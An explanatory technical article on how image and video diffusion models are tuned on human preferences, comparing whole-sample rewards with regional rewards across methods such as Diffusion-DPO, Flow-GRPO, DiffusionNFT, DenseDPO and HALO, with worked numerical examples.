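# Combining regional and whole-sample rewards when training generative models on preferences

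## How image and video generators are trained on preferences

In preference training, developers tune an image or video generator towards what people like. This follows pretraining, in which the generator learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures or clips, and it usually relies on one score or verdict for each complete sample. Such a score can miss a fault in one part of the sample. *Harness Local Rewards for Global Benefits* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the text-to-video model T2V-Turbo-v1, given the prompt "a dog wagging its tail happily", produced a clip that looks good at first glance, except that the dog has two tails. Someone rating the whole clip may well give it a decent mark, which would not show where the fault is.

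Some recent methods therefore add regional rewards, which score parts of a sample, to the usual whole-sample reward, although the two can conflict. Most of these methods modify one of three standard training objectives: Diffusion-DPO, group-relative training or DiffusionNFT.

### Diffusion models and latents

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. To save computation, they usually work on a compressed array called the latent instead of on pixels. An encoder turns a clip of $F$ frames, each $H \times W$ pixels, into a latent with fewer positions, $f \times h \times w$, and several numbers at each position. A decoder can turn the latent back into video. Positions in the latent correspond roughly to places in the picture, so the dog's tail occupies a particular patch of the latent in each frame.

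During training, the developers mix the latent $x_0$ of a real sample with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the proportions of clean latent and noise, from nearly clean at small $t$ to almost pure noise at the last step, $T$. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, summed over every position in the latent. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a clean latent remains.

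Many newer systems use a variant called flow matching, which mixes sample and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ instead of the noise. This changes preference training only slightly. In *DenseDPO*, for example, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) write the ordinary preference loss for video with velocity errors instead of noise errors.

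### Reward models

A reward model predicts how people would rate a sample. Developers used to rely on fixed metrics, such as the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its text, but these often agree poorly with human judgement, according to *FIRM-Video* (2026). The widely used image reward models ImageReward, PickScore and HPS learned from human annotations instead.

The usual training data are preference pairs: two images for the same prompt, with a record of which one an annotator preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. If $r(x,c)$ is the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$, the probability that people prefer the winner $x^w$ to the loser $x^l$ is

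$$P(x^w \succ x^l) = \sigma\big(r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. Once trained, a pointwise reward model, the kind that *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) deals with, needs only one prompt and one image, and returns a single real number.

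Video reward models often return several scores. VideoScore, a vision-language model fine-tuned on human ratings, gives five scores between 1 and 4 for aspects such as visual quality and agreement with the prompt, and Wang and colleagues average them into one reward. The reward model in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) scores visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately. It computes the visual and motion scores before processing the prompt, so that the prompt can't affect them. Developers can use these separate scores to find which quality is lacking, but each score still covers the whole clip.

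### Diffusion-DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted the method, originally developed for language models, to diffusion models in 2024 under the name Diffusion-DPO.

The derivation starts from an objective that favors samples with high reward but penalizes the generator for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the pretrained generator. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, a sample's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, leaving a loss in terms of the generator's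 own probabilities.

A diffusion model cannot easily compute the probability of a finished image. Diffusion-DPO gets around this by splitting the problem into denoising steps. Each step is a Gaussian distribution, and for Gaussians the log-ratio of probabilities reduces to a difference of squared prediction errors. Write $E^w_\theta$ for the squared noise error of the model in training on the winner, $E^w_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy latent, and $E^l_\theta$ and $E^l_{\text{ref}}$ for the same two errors on the loser. The loss for one pair at one step is then

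$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T\,\big[(E^w_\theta - E^w_{\text{ref}}) - (E^l_\theta - E^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

and training averages it over pairs, steps and draws of noise. The first inner bracket is negative when the model denoises the winner better than the reference does. The second is positive when it denoises the loser worse. Both push the argument of the sigmoid up and the loss down.

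Suppose the reference model's error is 1.00 on both samples and $\beta T = 10$. The last column below gives $1-\sigma$, the factor that scales the gradient for this pair.

| Situation | $E^w_\theta$ | $E^l_\theta$ | Loss | $1-\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Winner better, loser worse | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Winner worse, loser better | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
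| Both worse, loser more so | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The tuned model and the reference start out identical, and the update lowers the error on the winner while raising it on the loser. As the gap grows, the factor shrinks and the update weakens. If the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, the update is strong. The value of $\beta$ determines how soon the update weakens. With $\beta T = 100$, the gap in the second row would already bring the factor close to zero, which keeps the tuned model near the reference.

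The last row of the table shows a weakness: the loss is the same as in the second row, even though the model has become worse at denoising both samples. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Diffusion-SDPO* when tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. The errors on winners and losers both tended to rise while the gap between them widened as intended. The sigmoid factor cannot correct this because it scales both gradients equally. Their remedy shrinks the loser's gradient whenever it would harm the winner. In theory, this stops the winner's error from rising, to a first approximation. The practical version estimates how much of the loser's gradient is safe to keep from the network's outputs alone, and adds a safety margin to cover what that estimate misses.

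*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the squared error in the loss, which treats every direction in latent space alike even though some changes keep an image natural and others spoil it. The new error measure penalises the riskier directions more, and the paper reports an average win rate above 60% against existing methods. Neither this method nor the previous one changes the preference judgement, which still applies to the image as a whole.

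### Group-relative training

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also comes from language-model training, the generator produces new samples during training, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. *Lens* (2026), a paper on efficient text-to-image training, describes DPO-style methods as simpler and more stable than GRPO. An advantage of GRPO is that it gives feedback on what the model currently produces.

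Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought the method to flow-matching models. They first had to add randomness. A flow model's ordinary sampler is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, whereas reinforcement learning needs to try out alternatives. They replaced the sampler with a random one that keeps the same distribution of latents at every step. Training then repeats a short cycle. For one prompt the model generates a group of $G$ images, the reward function scores each finished image, and the scores become advantages:

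$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of image $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean score of its group and $s$ is the group's standard deviation. A sample's advantage is therefore the number of standard deviations its score lies above or below its group's mean. Suppose four clips of the happy dog score 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2. The mean is 2.9 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The update makes the denoising steps behind the upper two clips more probable and those behind the lower two less probable. If the clip that scored 3.0 is the one with two tails, the update also trains the model towards producing the extra tail.

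Two mechanisms keep the updates moderate. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of a step by more than a set proportion in one round. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the model close to its pretrained version. Liu and colleagues made training more than four times faster, without lowering the final reward, by sampling with 10 denoising steps during training and returning to the usual 40 afterwards.

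Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks object counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%. The accuracy of text rendered inside images rose from 59% to 92%.

The same experiments show why the KL penalty matters. Without it, the model still reached 95% on GenEval, but its score on DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, DeQA stayed at 4.01. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward but does not improve, or even harms, what the reward was meant to measure. Reward hacking can also reduce variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality did not drop, but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports excessive colour saturation in models trained on HPS.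 Adding a reward for images free of artifacts reduced the problem but sometimes lowered aesthetic scores slightly.

Flow-GRPO also doesn't solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward. It gives all denoising steps of an image the same advantage. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, point out that early steps settle the composition and late steps the fine detail, so training can reward an early mistake if a later step repairs it. They estimate the finished image from each intermediate latent, score the estimate, and credit each step with the change in score it produced. Training converged faster than with Flow-GRPO. Their method varies credit between steps, but every region of the image still receives the same credit within a step.

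### DiffusionNFT

Flow-GRPO has to record the sampling path and compute the probability of every step. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both by using the noising process of ordinary pretraining. It generates a group of images, keeps only the final images and not the intermediate steps, adds fresh noise to them, and trains the network to predict the velocity. The reward determines whether an image serves as a good or a bad example.

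For this they convert the raw reward into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r^{\text{raw}} - \text{mean}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $Z$ is a normalising constant, for instance the standard deviation of rewards across all prompts. With $Z = 0.5$, the four dog clips receive 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The loss for each sample is

$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\|v^+_\theta - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^-_\theta - v\|^2$$

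where $v$ is the velocity that belongs to this image and this noise. The positive prediction $v^+_\theta = (1-\beta)v^{\text{old}} + \beta v_\theta$ lies between the old model's prediction and the new one's. The negative prediction $v^-_\theta = (1+\beta)v^{\text{old}} - \beta v_\theta$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old model. (This $\beta$ has a different job from the one in Diffusion-DPO.) Fitting the positive term pulls the new model towards the image, and fitting the negative term drives it away. When the new model still equals the old one, the two forces add up to a push proportional to $2r-1$. A clip with $r = 0.8$ attracts the model, one with $r = 0.2$ repels it equally hard, and one at exactly 0.5 has no effect.

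DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. DiffusionNFT's score starts low because it switches off classifier-free guidance, a common sampling aid that Flow-GRPO uses. However, *DiffusionART* (2026) reports that DiffusionNFT becomes unstable unless developers carefully tune how slowly the sampling model follows the trained one. On a 13-billion-parameter video model, DiffusionART's method took about a twelfth of the computing time to match the late-stage rewards of DiffusionNFT and a fast version of Flow-GRPO.

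### The same credit for every place

In their standard form, all three objectives give every position in a sample the same credit. Diffusion-DPO sums the squared errors over the whole latent before it compares the winner and loser, so a single factor scales the update everywhere. In Flow-GRPO, each denoising step is a Gaussian with the same spread at every position, so its log-probability is a sum over positions, and one advantage multiplies the entire sum. DiffusionNFT weights the errors of a whole image by one value of $r$.

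The updates vary from place to place because prediction errors do, but the preference signal adds nothing to that variation. If the two-tailed dog wins its comparison, the second tail counts as a success just like the fur and the grass. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2025) call this a spatial credit assignment problem in *Seeing What Matters*. Good regions can also be penalized for bad ones. *TeleBoost* (2026) gives the example of an otherwise cinematically perfect video in which a hand collapses at the three-second mark. A low score for that video can lead the model to suppress the background and lighting, even though nothing was wrong with them.

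## What a single score for a whole sample misses

A score for a whole sample often works like an average of its parts, and a high average can hide one bad part. Suppose a judge divides each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and gives every patch a score between 1 and 4. (HALO, the method in *Harness Local Rewards for Global Benefits*, uses patch scores.) In one picture, eight patches score 3.5 and the ninth, which contains a mangled hand, scores 1.0. Another picture has no faults and scores 3.2 everywhere. The averages are

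$$\frac{8 \times 3.5 + 1.0}{9} \approx 3.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9 \times 3.2}{9} = 3.20$$

so the picture with the mangled hand wins. Diffusion-DPO would then train the generator to denoise that picture better, hand included.

The more parts a sample has, the more easily the others can make up for a bad one. If one patch out of $N$ scores $b$, the sample still beats a rival that scores $s$ throughout when the other patches score more than $s + (s-b)/(N-1)$. In the example, that threshold is 3.475. If the picture is instead one second of a five-second clip, and the hand is mangled only in that second, there are 45 patches and the threshold falls to 3.25. A barely visible gain in sharpness elsewhere then makes up for the hand. In experiments with LoGo, a training method for long videos, the gains from regional scores grew with the length of the video, which fits this pattern.

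Real reward models are neural networks, though, and don't have to average quality across a picture. They could learn to lower the score sharply for one bad hand, as many people would. Two problems are still possible: a fault may go undetected, so the score doesn't drop, or it may be misattributed, so the score drops but training penalizes every position for it. A better reward model can fix the first problem, but it can't fix the second by itself as long as training receives only one number.

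### Undetected faults

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* tests whether reward models can detect artifacts, using 202 pairs of images for the same prompts. In each pair, one image is free of artifacts and the other has a visible structural fault. A reward model gets one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Eight existing reward models scored between 0.39 and 0.68. HPS scored 0.53. A reward based on an object detector tied on 143 of the pairs.

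ArtifactReward, the paper's own reward for artifact-free images, reached 0.80. Its score is computed from the probability that a general vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. Because ArtifactReward also gives one number for the whole image, the poor results of the other eight models come from what they learned to measure, not from the use of a single number.

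### Misattributed faults

If the winner and loser of a comparison differ in only one patch, and training adds the same noise to both, their errors should cancel everywhere else, so the comparison alone might locate the fault. Wu and colleagues tested this with the open image model FLUX.1-dev. They encoded 5,195 real images as latents of 128 by 128 positions and blurred the central 32 by 32 patch, or 6.25% of the area, at four strengths. The model then predicted the velocity for the intact and blurred versions under the same noise.

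Outside the patch, where the two latents were identical, the model still made larger errors on the blurred version, so the errors did not cancel. The gap grew with the strength of the blur. The network processes the latent as a whole, so blur in one place affects its predictions elsewhere. Wu and colleagues argue that the loser's larger error therefore dominates the Diffusion-DPO gradient, and that the update makes the model worse at regions that had no defects. They measured errors on a fixed model and did not train on these images, so the test shows that the conditions for this harm exist, but not that training causes it.

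### DenseDPO: a label for every second

Wu and colleagues propose DenseDPO, a method for video, in response to a bias in how people compare whole clips. Current generators make clean slow-motion clips fairly reliably, but fast movement often brings distorted limbs or flicker. When two clips for one prompt start from independent noise, one may be almost still and clean while the other has the requested movement and some artifacts. Annotators tend to pick the clean one because they object to the artifacts in the other, but training on that choice also penalises the movement.

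Reward models can inherit this bias. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 clips, made a frozen version of each by repeating a single frame for the full length, and compared it with the original. The reward model from *VisionReward* (2024), which learned its weights from human preferences, scored the frozen version higher in about 70% of cases. VideoReward, the model from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, averages its separate scores and preferred the frozen version in about 18 to 20% of cases.

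To remove the bias, DenseDPO makes both clips of a pair from one real video $x$. It adds two different draws of noise to copies of the video,

$$x^{i} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^{i}, \qquad i = 1, 2$$

with $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, and the generator denoises each copy from there. The early denoising steps, which settle the large movements, drop out. Both clips therefore keep the motion of the real video and differ mainly in details.

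Clips made this way also line up in time, so annotators can compare them second by second. For each one-second segment $f$, the label $l_f$ is $+1$ if the first clip is better and $-1$ if the second is. Write $d^{\,i}_f$ for the error of the model in training minus the reference model's error, on segment $f$ of clip $i$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-\beta \sum_f l_f\,\big(d^{\,1}_f - d^{\,2}_f\big)\Big)$$

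If every segment has the same label, the segment-level loss is the same as the ordinary loss. With separate labels, a clip can win in its first second and lose in its third. More than 60% of the pairs contained both kinds of segment, so a single label would have been wrong for part of each of those pairs. Tied segments don't contribute to the loss. The paper's formula puts the sum inside one sigmoid, so a single factor scales the update for all segments, whereas its pseudocode applies the sigmoid to each frame separately and then averages.

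The experiments compared three kinds of training on the same base model. Ordinary DPO used 30,000 pairs generated from independent noise, with one label each. StructuralDPO, a control, used 30,000 pairs made from real videos, also with one label each. DenseDPO used 10,000 of the StructuralDPO pairs, but labeled by segment. The table shows VisionReward's separate scores on VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion. "Dynamic degree" is the strength of the motion.

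| Training | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| StructuralDPO | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| DenseDPO, human labels | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| DenseDPO, GPT o3 labels | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |

Ordinary DPO improved everything except motion, which fell sharply. DenseDPO kept the motion of the pretrained model and roughly matched ordinary DPO on the rest. On MotionBench, a larger set of 419 prompts, dynamic degree was 0.858 with DenseDPO and 0.709 with ordinary DPO. Human raters also found DenseDPO's clips more dynamic and about equal in other respects.

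DenseDPO needed a third as many labelled pairs, but labelling 10,000 pairs by segment took about as long as labelling 30,000 pairs as whole clips. However, more than 80% of the segment-labelled pairs had at least one segment without a tie, while only about a third of the whole-clip comparisons produced a clear winner.

The control separates the effect of the pairs from that of the labels. Pairs made from real videos restored most of the motion but lowered visual quality, as the blur test would predict for clips that share so much intact content. Segment labels recovered the quality. To test whether this was only because annotators judge short segments more accurately, Wu and colleagues reduced the segment labels of each pair to one majority vote and trained on that. Visual quality was 0.342, almost the same as StructuralDPO's 0.341, so the benefit came from keeping the labels attached to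 their segments.

The accuracy of the labels matters too. Flipping 20% of them did limited harm, but flipping 40% cut visual quality from 0.376 to 0.250, which was worse than using half as many correct labels (0.305). In a smaller test with 5,000 videos, one-second segments beat two-second ones. Half-second segments did about as well as one-second ones but cost twice as much to label.

In the last row of the table, GPT o3, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, replaces the annotators. When shown two whole five-second clips, it agreed with the human choice 53% of the time, barely better than chance. On one-second segments it agreed 70% of the time, and a majority vote over its segment judgements raised agreement on whole clips to 71%. The model and the clips were the same, so judging shorter segments revealed differences it had missed in the whole clips. Training on its segment labels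 gave results close to those from human labels, but used 5.5 times as many videos.

A later comparison is less favourable, with only modest gains from targeting training more precisely in time. In *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran DenseDPO on another base model, Wan-VACE, at low resolution. On MotionBench prompts it scored 0.819 for the authenticity of individual frames, against 0.810 for ordinary DPO, and 0.162 against 0.161 for overall quality. Their own method, cIPO, adds noise to real videos, reconstructs them, and treats each reconstruction as the losing clip. A few frames have much larger errors than the rest, and cIPO trains only on the stretch with the largest errors. For each of two ways of making the losing clip, this raised frame authenticity by 0.015 compared with training on all frames.

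### Where the gradient goes

DenseDPO's labels identify when a clip goes wrong, but every part of the frame within a segment still shares one label. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), the training signal varies across the frame as well as over time. Like related methods, it needs a differentiable reward model, which makes it possible to compute a gradient showing how a small change to each pixel would alter the score. Training passes this gradient back through the decoder and the last few denoising steps into the generator. A map of the gradient shows which parts of the video the reward is pushing the generator to change.

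Diffusion-DRF uses a general vision-language model as its judge, with no further training. An automatic pipeline turns each prompt into specific yes/no questions about text alignment, physical plausibility and visual quality, and prepares reference answers with short explanations. For the questions on physics and quality, the judge also receives a real video with the same caption. The reward is the average log-probability that the judge assigns to the words of the reference answers.

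The paper maps the gradients of three rewards: this one, which uses a full set of questions; a single question about whether the video matches the prompt; and VideoReward (which the paper calls VideoAlign). In one example, the prompt asks for a turtle with a brown and black shell, but the generated shell has the wrong colours. VideoReward's gradient is diffuse or falls in the wrong places, while the gradient from the full set of questions is concentrated on the region that needs to change.

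The paper also measured the effect across many clips, since hand-picked maps are weak evidence. It inserted blur, noise or a short freeze into 200 clips and divided the damaged region's share of the gradient by its share of the video. An evenly spread gradient would score 1.0. The full reward scored 2.5, as the defects took up about 10% of the volume and received 25% of the gradient. With the same questions but only yes/no answers, the reward scored 1.3. Most of the increased concentration on the defects therefore came from the explanations.

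A second set of 200 clips had captions that did not mention the background. Questions about text alignment alone directed the gradient well to damaged objects that the caption mentioned (2.34) but hardly at all to damage in the background (1.05). Visual quality questions worked about equally well for both, at 2.12 and 2.15. A reward that only checks whether a clip matches its prompt will miss faults in anything the prompt leaves out.

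VideoReward appears in the maps but not in the quantitative results, so the comparison with a learned scalar reward relies on examples. Even with the full reward, three quarters of the gradient fell outside the defects. The full reward still outputs a single number for the whole video, and the localisation comes from differentiating through the judge, which Flow-GRPO and Diffusion-DPO do not do.

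More precisely targeted feedback did go along with better videos. Diffusion-DRF raised the base model's score on VBench-2.0, a broad video benchmark, from 52.99 to 55.38, compared with 53.55 for VideoReward and 53.30 for yes/no answers alone. In a blind test of how well videos followed their prompts, people preferred Diffusion-DRF in 29% of comparisons and the base model in 17%, with ties in the rest. But the gain depended on the matching real videos, since the score without them was 53.15, within the base model's usual variation. Training also took about three times as many GPU-hours as with VideoReward.

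### The case for whole-sample scores

Whole-sample labels take much less work to collect, because nobody has to mark where a fault lies. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model on about 5 million votes between pairs of images from more than 100 generators, gathered through the Arena leaderboard. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 29 people to find and mark defects in 600 generated images, which took each participant about ten hours, or roughly a minute per image.

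Some faults that people notice can't be tied to one part of an image. Of the 18,906 annotations that Hu and colleagues collected, 6,626 (35%) applied to the whole image, for faults such as an unnatural style, severe blur or breaches of common sense, like people in heavy winter clothes on a summer beach. The 35% overstates the share of faults with no specific location, because participants could also use a whole-image label when there were too many local defects to mark. The share also depends on the generator. Half of Imagen's pictures received a whole-image label, often for looking computer-generated, while Midjourney's looked more realistic but often had faults in the details.

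The checklist behind *VisionReward* also mixes local questions, such as whether hands and faces contain errors, with global ones, such as whether the image is symmetrical or rich. Camera movement can't be judged from a single patch either, because a pan is a relation between frames. Short segments can cut off an action. Wu and colleagues noticed that GPT o3 could not properly judge a cartwheel or a tennis stroke, partly because neither can be finished in one second. *Place-it-R1* (2026), a method for inserting objects into videos, therefore keeps a whole-video term to preserve coherence and the background, and adds a local term for the inserted object.

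With enough samples, a model can also learn about individual regions from a single score per sample. Suppose mangled hands occur independently of everything else in the picture. Samples with mangled hands will score slightly lower on average, but their backgrounds will be as good on average as those in other samples. Over many samples, the updates that wrongly reward or penalize backgrounds because of the hands cancel out, while the penalty for mangled hands remains.

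The number of samples this takes grows with the square of how much the fault is diluted. In the 3 by 3 example, the bad patch lowers the average by 0.28. If other factors make scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference reaches twice its standard error with about 26 samples of each kind. In the five-second clip, the drop is 0.056, a fifth as large, so it takes about 650 of each kind, 25 times as many.

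Collecting more whole-sample comparisons helps only with faults that lower the score, so it does nothing for undetected ones. It also fails when a fault tends to occur with something desirable. In video, for example, artifacts accompany fast motion, so more comparisons of whole clips would confirm the preference for slow clips instead of averaging it away.

Better pairs can replace some of those samples. In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) took images of people with correct anatomy and damaged one part of each, such as a hand, to create the losing image in the pair. They then trained FLUX.1-dev with plain DPO, using one label per pair, and used an automatic judge to count the images with anatomical errors. Pairs of independently generated images barely changed the error rate, from 41.7% to 41.5%, while the same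 number of pairs with one damaged part cut it to 29.3%. Giving the damaged region extra weight in the loss lowered it slightly further, to 28.3%. On another generator, SDXL, the independently generated pairs also helped, lowering the rate from 87.3% to 82.3%.

Plain DPO on the locally damaged pairs lowered FLUX.1-dev's score on HPSv3, a measure of general image quality, from 10.31 to 9.68. Adding weight to the damaged region raised it only to 9.72, but that version kept the ordinary weight on the rest of the image, so training could still penalize intact areas. Limiting how far training should separate winner from loser restored the quality. With both changes, Li and colleagues reached 10.36 and an error rate of 28.9%. In *Mind the Generative Details*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a stricter approach for video. They damage parts of real clips and apply the preference loss only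 to those parts. They report better fidelity, temporal coherence and human preference scores than other methods on two base models.

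## How regions are defined and scored

Developers of a regional reward must decide where the regions lie and how to score each one. HALO cuts every video along the same grid and has a model score the pieces. Some image-editing methods put boxes around the objects that an instruction changes. Two other approaches need no model to judge the regions. One damages part of a real video, so the damaged version should be worse than the original, and the other measures geometric errors in the video.

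### A fixed grid of patches

HALO divides each video into a 3 by 3 grid of patches, and each patch covers the same part of the frame for the entire clip. Wang and colleagues did not also divide the videos in time because current clips last only a few seconds, and they expected little extra information from doing so.

Wang and colleagues found no public reward model for patches, so they made one from VideoScore, which HALO also uses to score whole clips. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, supplied the training labels. For each patch, it received the prompt, the whole video, the patch and the patch's position in the grid. The whole video provides context, since a brown shape at the edge of a patch could be a second tail or part of another dog. GPT-4o scored the five aspects that VideoScore covers: visual quality, temporal consistency, amount of motion, agreement with the prompt,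 and agreement with facts and common sense. They had it use a scale from 0 to 10 to avoid too many identical scores, then converted the results to VideoScore's range of 1 to 4.

The dataset contained 4,428 labelled patches from 492 videos, and 60% of them went into training. Fine-tuning adjusted VideoScore to minimize the squared difference between its patch scores and GPT-4o's. VideoScore could already rate whole videos, so a fairly small set of labels was enough to adapt it.

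To check the scores, human annotators rated 360 patches on the same five aspects. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores put the patches in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The last column converts each correlation $\rho$ into the share of patch pairs that both sets would put in the same order, which is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arcsin\big(2\sin(\pi\rho/6)\big)$ if the scores are jointly normal.

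| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4o | 0.40 | 64% |
| GPT-4o and patch reward model | 0.61 | 71% |
| Human and patch reward model | 0.37 | 63% |

The patch reward model would therefore put more than a third of random patch pairs in the opposite order from the annotators, while guessing would get half wrong. That is a lot of noise for a training signal. Flipping a similar share of DenseDPO's segment labels, 40%, did more harm than halving the number of labels. The patch model is more reliable on pairs with a large gap in score. Under the same assumption, it agrees with the annotators about 80% of the time when the gap is twice its standard deviation. Training only on large gaps would give fewer labels with much less noise.

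The correlation of 0.37 is uncertain. With 360 patches, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 0.28 to 0.45, and patches from the same video are not independent, so the true range is probably wider. Annotators also make mistakes and differ in taste, which lowers the correlation for any model.

The way the annotators worked may have raised the correlation between their scores and the patch model's, though. Wang and colleagues gave them the whole video's scores as a reference, and the patch model started out as VideoScore, which had learned to predict such scores. If the annotators and the model both rate every patch of a good clip highly, their scores will correlate even when neither finds the faulty patch. This might explain why the correlation is higher than the value of about 0.24 (0.40 × 0.61) one would expect if the model had learned about human judgements only through GPT-4o.

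The paper prints all nine patch scores for two clips. The annotators' scores vary little between patches, taking only the values 1.8 and 2.2 in the first clip and 1.6 and 1.8 in the second. GPT-4o's scores for the second clip range from 1.0 to 2.3. It gave its lowest score to the top-left patch, which had received the better of the annotators' two scores.

Wang and colleagues also compared patch scores with whole-video scores. They generated five videos for each training prompt and averaged the nine patch scores of each video. For every pair of videos, they checked whether the same video had the higher score on both measures. Pairs that showed neither agreement nor disagreement were ties.

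| Aspect | Same preference | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 54.0% | 36.2% |
| Temporal consistency | 51.2% | 43.4% |
| Amount of motion | 43.2% | 47.5% |
| Agreement with the prompt | 54.0% | 36.6% |
| Factual consistency | 51.6% | 43.1% |

They take the disagreements as a sign that patch scores carry information that the video score lacks. But noise could produce the same figures, because two unrelated scores would disagree in about half of the pairs without ties. For the amount of motion, the two scores disagreed more often than they agreed. Averaging the nine patches also discards their positions, so this comparison can't show whether the patch model finds local faults.

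Wang and colleagues report significant variance between patches within a single video. They also sorted each video's nine scores from lowest to highest and found clear differences between the levels. Some difference would appear even if the scores were random, because the highest of nine numbers drawn from the same normal distribution is on average about three standard deviations above the lowest. After training with HALO, the scores rose at all nine levels, but the patch model that measured the rise had also supplied the training signal.

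A grid needs no detector and covers the whole frame, including things the prompt doesn't mention, but its lines cut through objects. If a hand lies across the corner where four patches meet, each patch contains only a finger or two. Agreement with the prompt is also hard to define for a patch, since most patches show only part of what the prompt describes, so the guidelines told annotators to compare each patch only with the related part of the text.

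### Boxes around edited objects

In image editing, the instruction usually names the objects that matter. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train SFReward, a reward model that receives the original image, the edited image and the instruction. For each edited region, SFReward returns a box, a label, two scores from 0 to 25 and a short explanation. One score measures how well the edit follows the instruction, and the other measures how well it preserves what should have stayed the same inside the box. Everything outside the boxes gets a single preservation score. SFReward also gives scores for the whole image, including two for perceptual quality.

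The training set contains 14,276 edits with an average of 2.3 edited regions each, and three quarters of the edits have more than one. Experts drew the boxes and wrote the labels. Gemini-3-Pro, a vision-language model from Google, supplied the scores and explanations, and people audited the results after an automatic check of their structure. Yang and colleagues used the data to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, which also learned to draw the boxes itself.

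They turn the scores of a region into one reward by taking the lower of its two scores, $m$, and the lower of the two perceptual quality scores for the whole image, $q$:

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{m\,q}}{C}$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. The background has only one score, which serves as its $m$. The paper gives sample output for the instruction "Change the man's shirt to red and add a tree in the background", with $q = 20$. The last column leaves out the division by $C$.

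| Region | Follows the instruction | Preserves the rest | $\sqrt{m\,q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 22 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Tree | 18 | 15 | 17.3 |
| Background | – | 21 | 20.5 |

The tree looks slightly unnatural and blends badly with the sky, so it gets the lowest reward. But because $q$ applies to the whole image, a fault in one region can lower the rewards of the others. If the tree had much worse artifacts and $q$ fell to 10, the shirt's reward would drop from 20.0 to 14.1 even though the shirt had not changed. The regional reward therefore still contains some whole-image reward. Yang and colleagues share $q$ across regions because they consider naturalness and artifacts to be qualities of the whole picture.

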